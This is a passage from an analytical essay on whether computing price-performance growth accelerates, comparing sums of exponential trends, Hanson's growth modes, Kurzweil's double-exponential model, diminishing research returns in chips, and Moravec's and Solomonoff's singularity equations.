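Biologists see the same effect in mixed populations. *Simultaneous growth of two cancer cell lines evidences variability in growth rates* (2014) analyses tumour cells whose clones grow at different rates. When a straight line is fitted to the logarithm of the cell count over a fixed number of days, the estimated growth rate is higher the later the fit begins, even though no clone has sped up.

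The variance depends on the square of the gap between rates, so small gaps produce very slow bends. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, found that slow-growing bottleneck industries took up a rising share of US sales and cut productivity growth by a total of 20 percentage points from 1948 to 2014. Jones and Tonetti put the gap between the productivity growth of machines and of people at 3 percentage points a year or more. Processors have outpaced memory by about 31 points a year. For the same shares and the same ρ, a gap ten times as wide makes the growth rate change a hundred times as fast, so growth in computing can bend within a few years, while growth in a national economy takes generations to bend.

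The formula also implies that if ρ is constant and each component grows at a steady rate, the combined growth rate can only move in one direction. In Nordhaus's index, the growth rate fell until 1985, jumped, and then fell again. Changes of benchmark may account for some of this, but if the falls are even partly real, no single combination of steady trends can produce the whole curve. At least one trend must have changed its rate or begun partway through, or the way the components combined must have changed.

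### Two trends that cross in 1940

The wartime bend alone is easy to imitate by adding two exponential trends that are equal in 1940, one doubling every four years and the other every two. These are Moravec's round figures for the doubling times before and after 1940.

| Year | Share of the faster trend | Growth rate of the total | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.1% | 0.17 | 4.0 years |
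| 1920 | 3% | 0.18 | 3.9 years |
| 1940 | 50% | 0.26 | 2.7 years |
| 1960 | 97% | 0.34 | 2.0 years |
| 1980 | 99.9% | 0.35 | 2.0 years |

The total rises about 2,000-fold from 1900 to 1940 and about 500,000-fold from 1940 to 1980. Both increases are within a factor of two of Moravec's figures. The total's growth rate doubles even though each trend grows at a constant rate.

The ratio of the fast trend to the slow one grows at the difference between their rates, 0.173 per year. For the fast trend to go from 10% of the total to 90%, the ratio has to rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. That takes ln 81 / 0.173, or about 25 years, from 1927 to 1953. With another value of ρ, the time is 25 years divided by the absolute value of ρ. A much sharper bend needs either a wider gap between the rates or components that substitute for each other more strongly than in a plain sum.

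The first row is the problem. Going back from 1940 to 1900, the fast trend halves every two years and the slow one every four, so the fast trend halves ten more times, a factor of 1,024. In 1900 it would have supplied about 0.1% of all computing. If the fast trend stands for electronic computers, it supplied none, because Moravec dates their appearance to World War II. It might instead stand for electronics in general, which engineers had developed for radio before anyone used it to calculate. But electronics would still have contributed nothing to computing until someone built an electronic computer, and a steady exponential can't start from zero.

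### Total capacity and the best machine

A sum of trends describes some measures of computing better than others. The world's total computing capacity is a sum, since a relay calculator in one office adds to the work an electronic computer does in another. An average over all spending, like Epoch AI's figure for AI chips, also behaves like a sum if buyers divide their money the same way each year.

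Buyers can choose the best machine on sale, so worse machines do not lower the best available price-performance. The trends should therefore be combined by taking their maximum, which reduces the 25-year transition to a sharp corner in 1940. Actual purchases fall somewhere between the gradual transition and the sharp corner because buyers do not all switch at once. Moravec suggested that stronger competition in the 1990s eliminated weak machines faster, which would have moved the market closer to the maximum.

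Both rules can apply to the same machine. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms use only the cheapest method for each task, but the tasks depend on one another like links in a chain. A computer buyer in the 1940s could choose electronics over relays, but slow memory still limited a fast processor. Better processors could bend the curve upward until memory became the limit and bent it back down.

Under the maximum rule, it matters less that electronic computers did not exist in 1900, since nobody would have bought one that gave a thousandth of the value. The rule fails because steady trends are equal when they cross and then separate too gradually to explain ENIAC's lead. In the example, the fast trend would have been less than three times as good as the slow one by 1946, but ENIAC was about 730 times as good as the relay-based Model 5 that year. At the example's rates, a lead of that size would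 take 38 years to build up, which would put the crossing in 1908. The growth rates of the best machines, 0.10 before the war and 0.27 after EDSAC, give almost the same answer.

Electronic computers therefore started far ahead of relays, rather than overtaking them after decades of steady improvement. Their faster improvement afterward can still explain why the curve stayed steeper, but that explanation depends on why electronics improved faster than moving parts, which the rules for combining trends assume rather than explain.

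A sum of two steady exponentials fits the timing of the late bend better. If the two trends grew at Nordhaus's average rates before and after 1985, 0.36 and 0.67 per year, the faster one would go from 10% to 90% of the total in 14 years, about as long as microcomputers took to go from a hobby to most of the market. This explanation also has a problem, because the desktop prices that Berndt and colleagues measured show a similar acceleration without any shift from mainframes. The fast trend would have to be something within desktops, such as the share of their value that came from chips.

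### Why feedback alone does not give lasting acceleration

The trends in these examples do not affect one another. In Moravec's account of the 1980s, however, better computers helped engineers design the next ones. The simplest kind of such feedback causes acceleration only briefly.

Suppose computing capacity C grows each year by 0.4 times the stock of knowledge K, and knowledge grows by 0.1 times C:

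C′ = 0.4K and K′ = 0.1C.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives C″ = 0.04C. Its solutions are combinations of e^(0.2t) and e^(−0.2t). The second term shrinks toward zero, so the growth rate of C approaches 0.2 per year. If C starts at 1 and K at zero, the growth rate climbs from zero to 0.15 after five years and 0.19 after ten, and never exceeds 0.2. If knowledge starts high and computing starts low, the growth rate begins above 0.2 and falls. The bend comes from the starting values and fades within a decade or two.

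The result also holds for larger systems. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes an economy in which every industry needs the products of others and firms reinvest everything they make. Whatever mix of goods it starts with, the economy settles into fixed proportions, and every industry then grows at the same rate. A matrix calculated from the industries' needs for materials and equipment converts each year's output into the next year's. Its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which output grows each year once the proportions are fixed. Kurzweil's most basic model, in which knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, is also linear, and its solution is a plain exponential.

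Growth can therefore keep accelerating only if the feedback is stronger than linear or some outside influence keeps changing its strength. It also matters which quantity the feedback is linear in. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) discusses a model by Ronald Lee that can produce double exponentials, in which the growth rates of population and technology depend linearly on the logarithms of both. Computers that helped design better computers could thus have bent the curve permanently only if each improvement raised the growth rate itself.

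### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried both a plain sum and the general formula on a much longer record, 54 estimates of world economic output over two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad De Long. Each exponential in the model stands for a "growth mode", a way of life with its own steady growth rate.

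| | Plain sum | General formula |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times of the modes | 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years | 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years |
| When each later mode became the largest | 4700 BC, 1730 and 1903 | 4856 BC and 2020 |
| ρ at each transition | 1 throughout | 2.4, then 0.094 |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Growth from 1900 to 2000, forecast from earlier data (actual: 37-fold) | 35-fold | 22-fold |

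The general formula needs only three modes, which Hanson calls hunting, farming and industry. The plain sum needs a fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, which has no obvious historical meaning and seems to serve only to make the industrial transition gradual enough. In the general formula, ρ controls how gradual each transition is. By the rule for transition times, farming's share went from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years at ρ = 2.4, compared with 5,800 for a plain sum. Industry's share takes about 430 years to make the same rise at ρ = 0.094, compared with 40 for a plain sum. Hanson interprets this to mean that farming competed with hunting for the same land and labor, while industry and farming helped each other.

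Hanson prefers the general formula, but the evidence for it is weak. It has as many free parameters as the sum and fits only slightly better, and it did much worse when forecasting the twentieth century from data up to 1900. Both formulas also overestimate later growth, the general formula by more. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman, while Hanson's fitted numbers imply a rise of about 2.7-fold under the general formula and 2.4-fold under the plain sum.

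In Hanson's comparison, a simple hyperbola, which accelerates smoothly to infinity in 2004, had an average error of 10%. This result seems to favor separate modes over continuous acceleration, but Roodman later fitted a model of continuous acceleration with random shocks, and most of the historical observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. As with computing, a good fit does not establish which process produced the growth.

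Roodman points out that in Hanson's model, every later mode was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but was too small to notice. This is the same problem as the 0.1% in 1900, on a larger scale. Even if the industrial mode had equaled the subsistence output of ten billion people in 1903, halving it every 15 years going backward would put it below one person's subsistence output by about 1405.

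Hanson offers some evidence that a fast mode can grow unnoticed for a while. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. If science drives the industrial mode, it was growing at the modern rate long before the economy was. But this evidence traces the mode back only to the eighteenth century.

Extending the pattern forward is even riskier. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before, so Hanson projected that the next mode would have a doubling time of one to three weeks, which he shortened to days in a later version of the paper. The projection relies on two transitions in economic output and a third taken from the evolution of animal brains.

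Hanson also suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, and may then begin quite suddenly. The mode therefore need not have existed earlier as a steady trend too small to see, and electronic computers look more like a sudden start than like such a trend. The bend would then have a separate cause, a new invention, but earlier growth would have determined roughly when that invention could arrive.

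## Growing knowledge multiplied by growing resources

If computing and knowledge each grow in proportion to the other, both eventually grow at a constant exponential rate, which is a straight line on a logarithmic plot. To make the growth rate itself rise, Kurzweil added a second exponential trend from outside this feedback loop. The full derivation is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

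### Kurzweil's equations

The model begins with two quantities. V is computing speed per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. They are linked by two assumptions:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

The first assumption is that twice the knowledge gives twice the computing for the same money. Kurzweil calls this conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, a better type of circuit and a processor that starts one instruction before finishing the last each raise speed by their own factor. The second assumption is that knowledge is never lost and that engineers add to it at a rate proportional to the power of their computers.

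Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), which grows at the constant rate c₁c₂. Kurzweil describes this as an ordinary Moore's law.

The model then adds resources, N, which grow exponentially at their own rate c₄:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) presents an earlier version of the model, in which N is expenditure on computation. The product NV is then the total computing that the world buys, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to it. This assumption is generous because it implies that a bank's payroll computer adds as much to chip design as an engineer's workstation of the same power.

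Substituting again and dividing by W gives the growth rate,

(dW/dt)/W = c₁c₂N = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t),

and integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)].

This is a double exponential. Price-performance is proportional to W, so it grows at the same rate, and that rate is proportional to spending. If spending doubles, price-performance improves twice as fast. If spending stays constant, the curve is a plain exponential. The loop between knowledge and computing produces exponential growth, but the growth rate rises only because spending, N, rises.

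The 2001 essay contains a slip at this step. Its solution raises one exponential to a power proportional to time, which gives e^(Ct²). The growth rate of that curve rises by a fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage, so the curve is superexponential but not a double exponential. Sandberg's survey of singularity models repeats the mistake, while the 2005 appendix has the correct form. Kurzweil fitted a true double exponential to the data in both versions.

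### The fitted curve

The 2001 essay plots 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and fits them with

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The curve starts from a floor of 10⁻¹¹ calculations per second, or one calculation about every 3,000 years. It is 6 powers of ten above the floor in 1900 and 20.4 in 2000. The floor corresponds to W₀, the knowledge that existed before anyone spent money on computing, and has no other historical meaning.

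The growth rate rises by a factor of 20.4/6 = 3.4 in a century, or about 1.2% a year, so it doubles every 57 years. It is 0.17 in 1900, 0.31 in 1950 and 0.57 in 2000, and the corresponding doubling times are 4.1, 2.2 and 1.2 years.

Kurzweil described the same data as doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. The formula's doubling times average 2.8 and 2.0 years over the first two periods, close to his figures. But the formula does not reach yearly doubling until about 2015, so the essay described faster growth in 2001 than its own formula gives. The difference matters when projecting the date at which $1,000 buys hardware as powerful as the brain, which the formula puts at about 2023.

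Nordhaus's growth rates are a harder test.

| Period | Average growth rate, Kurzweil's formula | Growth rate, Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.23 (from 1900) | 0.006 (from 1850) |
| 1945–1985 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 1985–2006 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The formula is close for the middle period. It misses the wartime bend almost entirely, because it predicts that computing improved about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, several times more than even Moravec's generous estimate. It also predicts a milder late bend than the actual one. A growth rate that rises by 1.2% a year cannot change much in a decade, so sharp bends must be noise around the curve or caused by something outside the model.

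### How fast resources grew

In the model, the 1.2% is also the growth rate of N. Kurzweil's appendix puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. If spending had grown at 1.2% a year to reach that level in 2005, the world would have spent about $510 billion on computing in 1950, a year before the UNIVAC I, and about $280 billion in 1900. Actual spending must have started far lower and grown far faster.

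In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so Nordhaus's growth rates imply how spending changed over time. Spending would have jumped about 75-fold at the end of World War II, fallen by half over the next few decades, and then more than tripled around 1985. A large jump in the 1940s is believable, but a fall by half between the first electronic computers and the early years of the personal computer is not.

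Perhaps N should be research spending, which is more closely tied to knowledge about computers. Research on chips has also grown quickly. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. The paper calculates the number of researchers by dividing the R&D spending of chip companies and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers. A narrower count, which excludes those companies' work on other products, rises eightfold.

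The blog Nintil recalculated the figures from the same data for only the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the makers of chipmaking equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses Bloom and colleagues' figure of 4.3% a year for the growth in research effort across the whole economy.

| Resource | Increase | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| N in Kurzweil's fit | 3.4-fold in a century | 0.012 |
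| Research effort, whole economy, 1930–2015 | about 36-fold | 0.042 |
| Chip research, narrow count, 1971–2014 | 8-fold | 0.048 |
| Chip research, broad count, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 0.067 |
| TSMC and equipment makers, 1995–2015 | 8.1-fold | 0.105 |

Every measured rate is at least three times the one in Kurzweil's fit. Taken literally, the model implies that an 18-fold rise in resources raises the growth rate 18-fold. A doubling time of two years in 1971 would have shrunk to about six weeks by 2014, and transistor counts would have risen about 10³⁸-fold, when they rose about a millionfold.

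Kurzweil could make the model fit by having the growth rate depend more weakly on resources, for instance on N raised to the power 0.18. With resources growing at 0.067 a year, the growth rate would then rise by the 1.2% a year he needs. But doubling the resources would raise the growth rate by only 13%, and he would need to explain why the effect is so small.

### Letting knowledge pay for resources

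Moravec objected to the extra exponential on different grounds, calling independent resource growth "pretty arbitrary". In the equations, spending depends only on the date, so it would have followed the same path even if computers had stopped improving in 1950.

Kurzweil's prose gives two reasons for N to depend on W. In the 2001 essay, more resources go into computing because it becomes more cost-effective, and in the 2005 appendix, better technology makes the economy grow. Sandberg asks why the equations leave out this dependence, and points out that any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would produce a finite-time singularity.

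To see why, let N be proportional to W^ε, where ε measures how strongly resources respond to knowledge. Then dW/dt = kW^(1+ε), the growth rate is g = kW^ε, and differentiating it gives

dg/dt = εg², so g(t) = g₀ / (1 − εg₀t).

The growth rate becomes infinite after 1/(εg₀) years, so weak feedback delays the singularity but does not prevent it. If the initial doubling time is two years, this takes less than three years when ε is 1, about 29 years when it is 0.1, and nearly 300 years when it is 0.01.

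This curve is the power function that Nagy and colleagues fitted, with λ equal to −ε. The historical data could not clearly distinguish it from a double exponential, so a good fit to Kurzweil's curve is not evidence that resources grew independently.

Later data is more useful. An ε of about 0.04 would reproduce the late rise in Nordhaus's average growth rate. It would also put the singularity at about 2030 and growth in 2025 at about 4 per year, or a doubling every two months. Epoch AI's growth rate for AI chips is a tenth of that rate. If feedback of this strength operated in the twentieth century, it has since weakened.

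Kurzweil ruled out stronger feedback because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite matter and energy. He preferred a W log W term, which also gives a double exponential. Sandberg answers that a model can be accurate for decades and stop applying before its singularity. This seems right, since computer sales could have paid for computer research in 1980 even if infinite knowledge in 2030 is impossible.

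### Diminishing returns

Economists had already encountered the problem of resources growing much faster than progress. In 1990 Paul Romer modelled the stock of ideas, A, as growing in proportion to both the number of researchers and A itself. Kurzweil's dW/dt = c₁c₂NW is the same equation, with resources in place of researchers.

In the mid-1990s Charles Jones pointed out that research effort had risen enormously while economic growth had stayed about the same, and proposed a version of Romer's model with diminishing returns. Romer came to agree that something like it was needed. In a 2018 interview, he said his own model "predicted much too fast an acceleration in the rate of growth" (quoted in Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*).

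With S for research effort, the modified equation is

dA/dt = θSA^φ.

The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for more. Dividing by A gives the growth rate,

g = θSA^(φ−1).

Research productivity, the growth rate per unit of effort, is therefore θA^(φ−1). As the technology level A rises, productivity stays constant if φ is 1, as in Romer's model and Kurzweil's, and falls if φ is less than 1.

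Now let effort grow at a steady rate n. Taking logarithms of the growth rate and differentiating gives

(dg/dt)/g = n − (1 − φ)g.

Growing effort pushes g up, and falling research productivity pulls it down. The two balance when

g = n/(1 − φ).

g moves toward this level from above or below. Technology ends up on a straight line on a logarithmic plot even though the resources behind it grow exponentially.

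| φ | Constant effort | Exponentially growing effort |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Finite-time singularity | Finite-time singularity, sooner |
| Equal to 1 | Exponential | Double exponential |
| Below 1 | Growth rate falls toward zero | Exponential at rate n/(1 − φ) |

For chips, n is about 0.07 on the broad count and g is about 0.35, so 1 − φ is about 0.2 and φ is about 0.8. Each doubling of the number of transistors then lowers research productivity by 13%. That is barely noticeable from one generation of chips to the next, but over twenty doublings it compounds to a 16-fold fall, close to the measured 18-fold fall. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to about eight by 2014.

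Bloom and colleagues describe density as growing at 35% a year, which matches a doubling every two years only if 0.35 is a continuous growth rate. The annual increase is then 41%. Nintil treats 35% as the annual increase and calculates a 404-fold gain over twenty years, but ten doublings give about a thousandfold gain. The counts that Guzey and colleagues use rise 1.16-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, which gives a continuous rate of 0.32 and a φ still close to 0.8.

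The equation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has another exponent, λ, on research effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, for example because they duplicate each other's work. The steady growth rate is then λn/(1 − φ), so the chip data determines only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, because halving both gives the same straight line.

The same work also includes a version in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of effort, and past discoveries do not make new ones harder. If effort grows exponentially, the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, producing the e^(Ct²) curve of Kurzweil's 2001 slip. This curve accelerates far less than the double exponential but still too much to fit the chip data. If the industry had begun with the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, an 18-fold increase in that number would have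 raised the growth rate by about 40%, but the actual growth rate of density stayed roughly constant.

### Disputes over the eighteenfold rise

Most criticism of Bloom and colleagues concerns their definition of an idea as something that raises technology by a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues show that measured research productivity depends heavily on this definition. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because the transistor count grew a millionfold while research effort grew 18-fold.

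Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal and then be surprised that doubling the density of an extremely dense chip takes more work than doubling that of a primitive one. It overcounts the doublings since the early 1970s, giving 25 when there had been about 20 by 2014, but its point does not depend on the exact number.

Fixed percentages are the right unit for a bend on a logarithmic plot, though, because the equation only has to describe how much effort it takes to keep the slope constant. Bloom and colleagues conceded that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?", which is the question here, would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper.

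Guzey and colleagues also dispute the number itself. They start with the narrow estimate of an eightfold rise. If half of semiconductor research had moved to other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the rise would be fourfold. If the industry's researchers had also become only a quarter as productive because the most talented people went into software, there would be no rise. Finally, if large old companies made research twice as hard, there would be a fall.

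Guzey and colleagues themselves say that constant effort is implausible and that the exercise only shows how fragile the estimate is. Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anyone believes that as many researchers of constant quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. They also argue that dividing spending by wages already allows for a loss of talent, since less able researchers earn less. This holds only if pay tracks ability fairly closely, and Guzey and colleagues say the paper offers no evidence that it does.

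The last assumption differs from the others because the shape of the curve doesn't depend on it. Even if bureaucracy caused the fall in research productivity, the industry still needs more people to keep density on its trend line. The cause does matter to anyone trying to reverse the decline.

Nintil first suspected that one company might account for the result. Intel's R&D budget grew 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015 and AMD's only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors later improved faster. But AMD had stopped making its own chips, so TSMC and the equipment makers paid for part of the research behind them. Spending at those firms rose about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or 8.1-fold after dividing by wages. Nintil gets almost the same result by adjusting for inflation, but it divides by 1.8 when prices had risen by only 55.5%, and correcting this makes the increase tenfold. Nintil concludes that no plausible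 selection of firms gives constant research productivity.

### Newer estimates

Two recent studies of American companies seem to contradict all this. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the return on an extra dollar of research had doubled since the 1970s. They also argue that if research productivity had fallen steeply, managers would have noticed and cut their research budgets, but real R&D spending grew.

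In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched patents to nearly all US private employers. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a 1% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with a 0.26% increase in its patents. By the mid-2010s, it was associated with a 0.48% increase.

Neither result changes the figures for chips. Patents have no fixed connection to transistor density, so an industry could file more patents per dollar while each one added less to density. A company's return is also different from its industry's progress. Ando and colleagues explain the higher returns partly by competition, with new products making rivals' products obsolete sooner. A chip company could therefore earn more from its research by taking sales from competitors, even while the industry needed more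 researchers for each doubling. This competition would also explain why managers did not cut their budgets.

Fort and colleagues' more relevant criticism is that researchers can fit the equation to any data by choosing a different rate of diminishing returns for each period and industry. In chips, for example, effort on the narrow count grew at 0.048 a year from 1971 to 2014, which gives a φ of 0.86. For TSMC and the equipment makers after 1995, effort grew at 0.105, and if density still grew at 0.35, φ would be 0.70. The different mix of firms may explain the difference, but the difference makes 0.8 a rough summary of four decades rather than a constant. There is good evidence that research productivity in chips is falling, but not for the exact law by which it falls.

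### What a bend would require

Suppose φ stays at 0.8 and the growth rate of research effort doubles, from 0.07 to 0.14 a year. The growth rate of technology eventually doubles too, from 0.35 to 0.70, but it takes about 8 years to get halfway and 21 years to get 90% of the way. It averages only 0.46 over the first ten years. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, with φ raised to 0.9 to keep the same straight line, the adjustment takes twice as long.

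A sudden increase in the level of effort has the opposite effect. If companies double their research staff and then go back to the old rate of hiring, the growth rate of technology doubles at once, to 0.70, but falls to 0.47 after ten years and keeps falling toward 0.35. Technology ends up 32 times better than it would have been, but improving at the original rate. On a graph, this would look like a bend for about a decade and later like a jump.

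The wartime bend could have begun with such a surge in research effort. In this model, raising growth from Nordhaus's pre-war rate to his post-war rate would again take a 75-fold increase, this time in research effort, which is conceivable given that governments at war began to pay for electronic computers. But the growth rate should then have fallen fastest in the first years after the surge, and in Nordhaus's figures it barely changed for two decades and fell most between 1975 and 1985. The value of φ also comes from research on integrated circuits, and there is no reason to expect the same value for the first years of vacuum-tube computing.

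If a surge in chip research caused the late bend, the model predicts faster growth in transistor counts after 1985, when Nordhaus's price-performance series turned upward. But in Tuomi's figures for Intel's processors, transistor counts grew more slowly after the 80386, which came out in 1985.

The additional growth must therefore have come from how engineers used the transistors, from their price, or from the mix of machines in the data. Speed per dollar scales with density times speed per transistor, divided by price per chip, so higher speed per transistor or cheaper chips could have steepened the curve even if density stayed on or fell below its earlier trend.

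## Computers that help to design their successors

Engineers can get more speed from the same number of transistors by arranging them better, and during the 1980s they moved much of that design work from drafting boards to computers. Each generation of machines could then have shortened the work of designing the next. Vernor Vinge described this loop in the 1993 essay that introduced the term "technological singularity". Sandberg notes that Vinge thought automated design was already influencing progress in computing and gave companies a strong incentive to automate further. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) added equations, which Vinge's essay lacked.

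### People, computers, or both

The equations use the same two quantities as Kurzweil's resource model, knowledge W and computing speed V, but Moravec linked them differently. Kurzweil assumed that twice the knowledge gives twice the speed. Moravec assumed that each extra unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor:

V = e^W.

The growth rate of V is then dW/dt, the pace at which knowledge accumulates. Moravec chose units that make every constant equal to one.

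If a fixed number of people work without help from computers, knowledge accumulates at a constant rate. Then dW/dt = 1, W = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law.

If computers do all the work, knowledge accumulates in proportion to their speed. Then dW/dt = V, and the solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises to zero. Speed doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it doubles infinitely many times before t = 0.

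Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more:

dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1).

The growth rate is now 1 + V. While V is far below 1, people do nearly all the design work and the line on a logarithmic plot is almost straight. If the singularity is s human-only doubling times away, the growth rate is 1/(1 − 2^(−s)) times the rate people would achieve alone. The table assumes that people alone would double speed every two years.

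| Years before the singularity | Growth rate relative to people alone | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.001 | 24 months |
| 10 | 1.03 | 23 months |
| 4 | 1.33 | 18 months |
| 2 | 2 | 12 months |
| 1 | 3.4 | 7 months |

The growth rate ten years before the end would be only 3% above normal, a difference far too small to notice in data as uneven as the historical record.

The table contains the doubling times that Moravec reported for real computers, but they follow one another too quickly. In the equation, the doubling time falls from 18 months to 12 in two years, and the singularity comes two years later. Moravec reported that the same fall took more than a decade for real machines.

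Weaker feedback would spread the acceleration over a longer period. If the computers' contribution grows only as the sixth root of their speed, every interval in the table becomes six times as long. A doubling time of 18 months in 1985 then implies 21 or 22 months in 1970 and 12 months in 1997. This version matches Moravec's figures well, but it puts the singularity in 2009. Either the feedback weakened after 1997, or something else caused much of the acceleration.

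### How weak the feedback can be

Moravec called the assumption that V = e^W "surely too optimistic". The assumption came from thinking about independent innovations, which multiply each other's effects. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a larger body of knowledge may take more computing.

He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. Whether they still produce a singularity depends on how long unlimited growth takes. If dx/dt = f(x), a small step dx takes a time of dx/f(x), so the time needed to go from 1 to infinity is

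T = ∫₁^∞ dx/f(x).

If this total is finite, there is a singularity. The same calculation works for knowledge, W, starting from W = 0. When computers do all the work, the singularity arrives after 1 unit of time if speed is V = e^W, 2 units if the exponent is the square root of W, and 24 units if it is the fourth root. Weakening the link between knowledge and speed in this way delays the singularity but does not remove it. In Moravec's trials, the singularity disappeared only when speed was proportional to knowledge, which gives ordinary exponential growth.

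Moravec also found a singularity in a case where he had not expected one. Suppose the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, W. Total computing power, V, is then W². If knowledge grows at a rate equal to this computing power plus a constant contribution from human work, dW/dt = 1 + W². The solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Moravec could not solve the cases between V = W and V = W².

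Four years later, Moravec (2003) found the boundary in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, using a single quantity x that starts at 1 and drives its own growth.

| Equation for dx/dt | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x | e^t | Exponential |
| x(1 + ln x) | exp(e^t − 1) | Double exponential |
| x(1 + ln x)(1 + ln(1 + ln x)) | exp(exp(e^t − 1) − 1) | Triple exponential |
| x(1 + ln x)² | exp(t/(1 − t)) | Singularity at t = 1 |
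| x^(1 + 1/n) | (n/(n − t))^n | Singularity at t = n |

With a logarithmic term, each doubling of x adds the same amount to the growth rate. With a power above 1, each doubling raises the growth rate by the same percentage, so successive doublings take less and less time, and the total time is finite. A power closer to 1 only delays the singularity, as weak feedback from knowledge to resources does. The region between exponential growth and a singularity contains computable curves, each faster than the last, and Moravec could keep adding layers of logarithms without reaching the end of it.

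Kurzweil defended the logarithmic term in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes. He found it hard to justify theoretically that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than 1, but he thought a network could justify a logarithm. If the number of Internet users doubles, the network serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only logarithmically, so the total value for n users is proportional to n log n. Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb, values a network in proportion to n², and knowledge would reach a singularity if it grew at a rate proportional to its own square.

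The weak point is the inference from diminishing value to a logarithm. Suppose the value to each user instead grew as n^0.1. As a network expanded from a thousand users to a billion, the logarithm would triple and n^0.1 would quadruple. Nobody can measure the Internet's value to a user well enough to tell these apart, yet a total value of n log n gives a double exponential and n^1.1 gives a singularity. The argument also concerns how useful a network is to its members, which need not determine how fast they make discoveries.

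The table's equations show why historical data are not enough to justify the double exponential, although Kurzweil suggested they might be. If the growth rates x(1 + ln x) and x^1.1 start out equal, the x^1.1 rate is lower at every level of x until x has risen about 5 × 10¹⁵-fold. That is thousands of times the total gain in Moravec's data, which is roughly a trillionfold. The x^1.1 curve, which ends in a singularity, could therefore look milder than the double exponential over the entire century. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to rank their fitted curves.

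Another researcher, Hamacher, objected that the equations are too coarse because they leave out competition, coordination and the allocation of resources. Sandberg describes Hamacher's alternative, in which producers decide how much to make based on the last price, and buyers' demand then sets a new one. Depending on the shapes of the supply and demand curves, such a market can settle down, cycle or fluctuate chaotically. This model allows for events like the chip glut of the 1980s, which Moravec's smooth equations exclude.

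### Solomonoff's hired machines

Well before this exchange, Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine learning, had put money into the loop explicitly. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a future in which a machine can do the work of a human computer scientist and anyone with a budget can buy more of them. Let c be the size of the research community, with the human part equal to 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. If R is the rate of spending on machine researchers, then

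dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

In the second equation, the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff believed that human researchers were halving the cost of computing every four years, so A is 0.693/4, or 0.173. When machines have doubled the size of the research community, the halving time falls to two years.

Dividing one equation by the other gives dx/dc = Ac/R, so x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Substituting this into the first equation gives

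dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

The community therefore grows roughly as the square of its own size, and c becomes infinite at a finite date.

Solomonoff's main example has R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, about the size of the research community, would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving every four years would bring that down to $100 million, and spending $10 million a year would then add a tenth of the human community in the first year. The time to infinity is

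T = ∫₁^∞ dc/(0.0134 + 0.0866c²) = 11.0 years.

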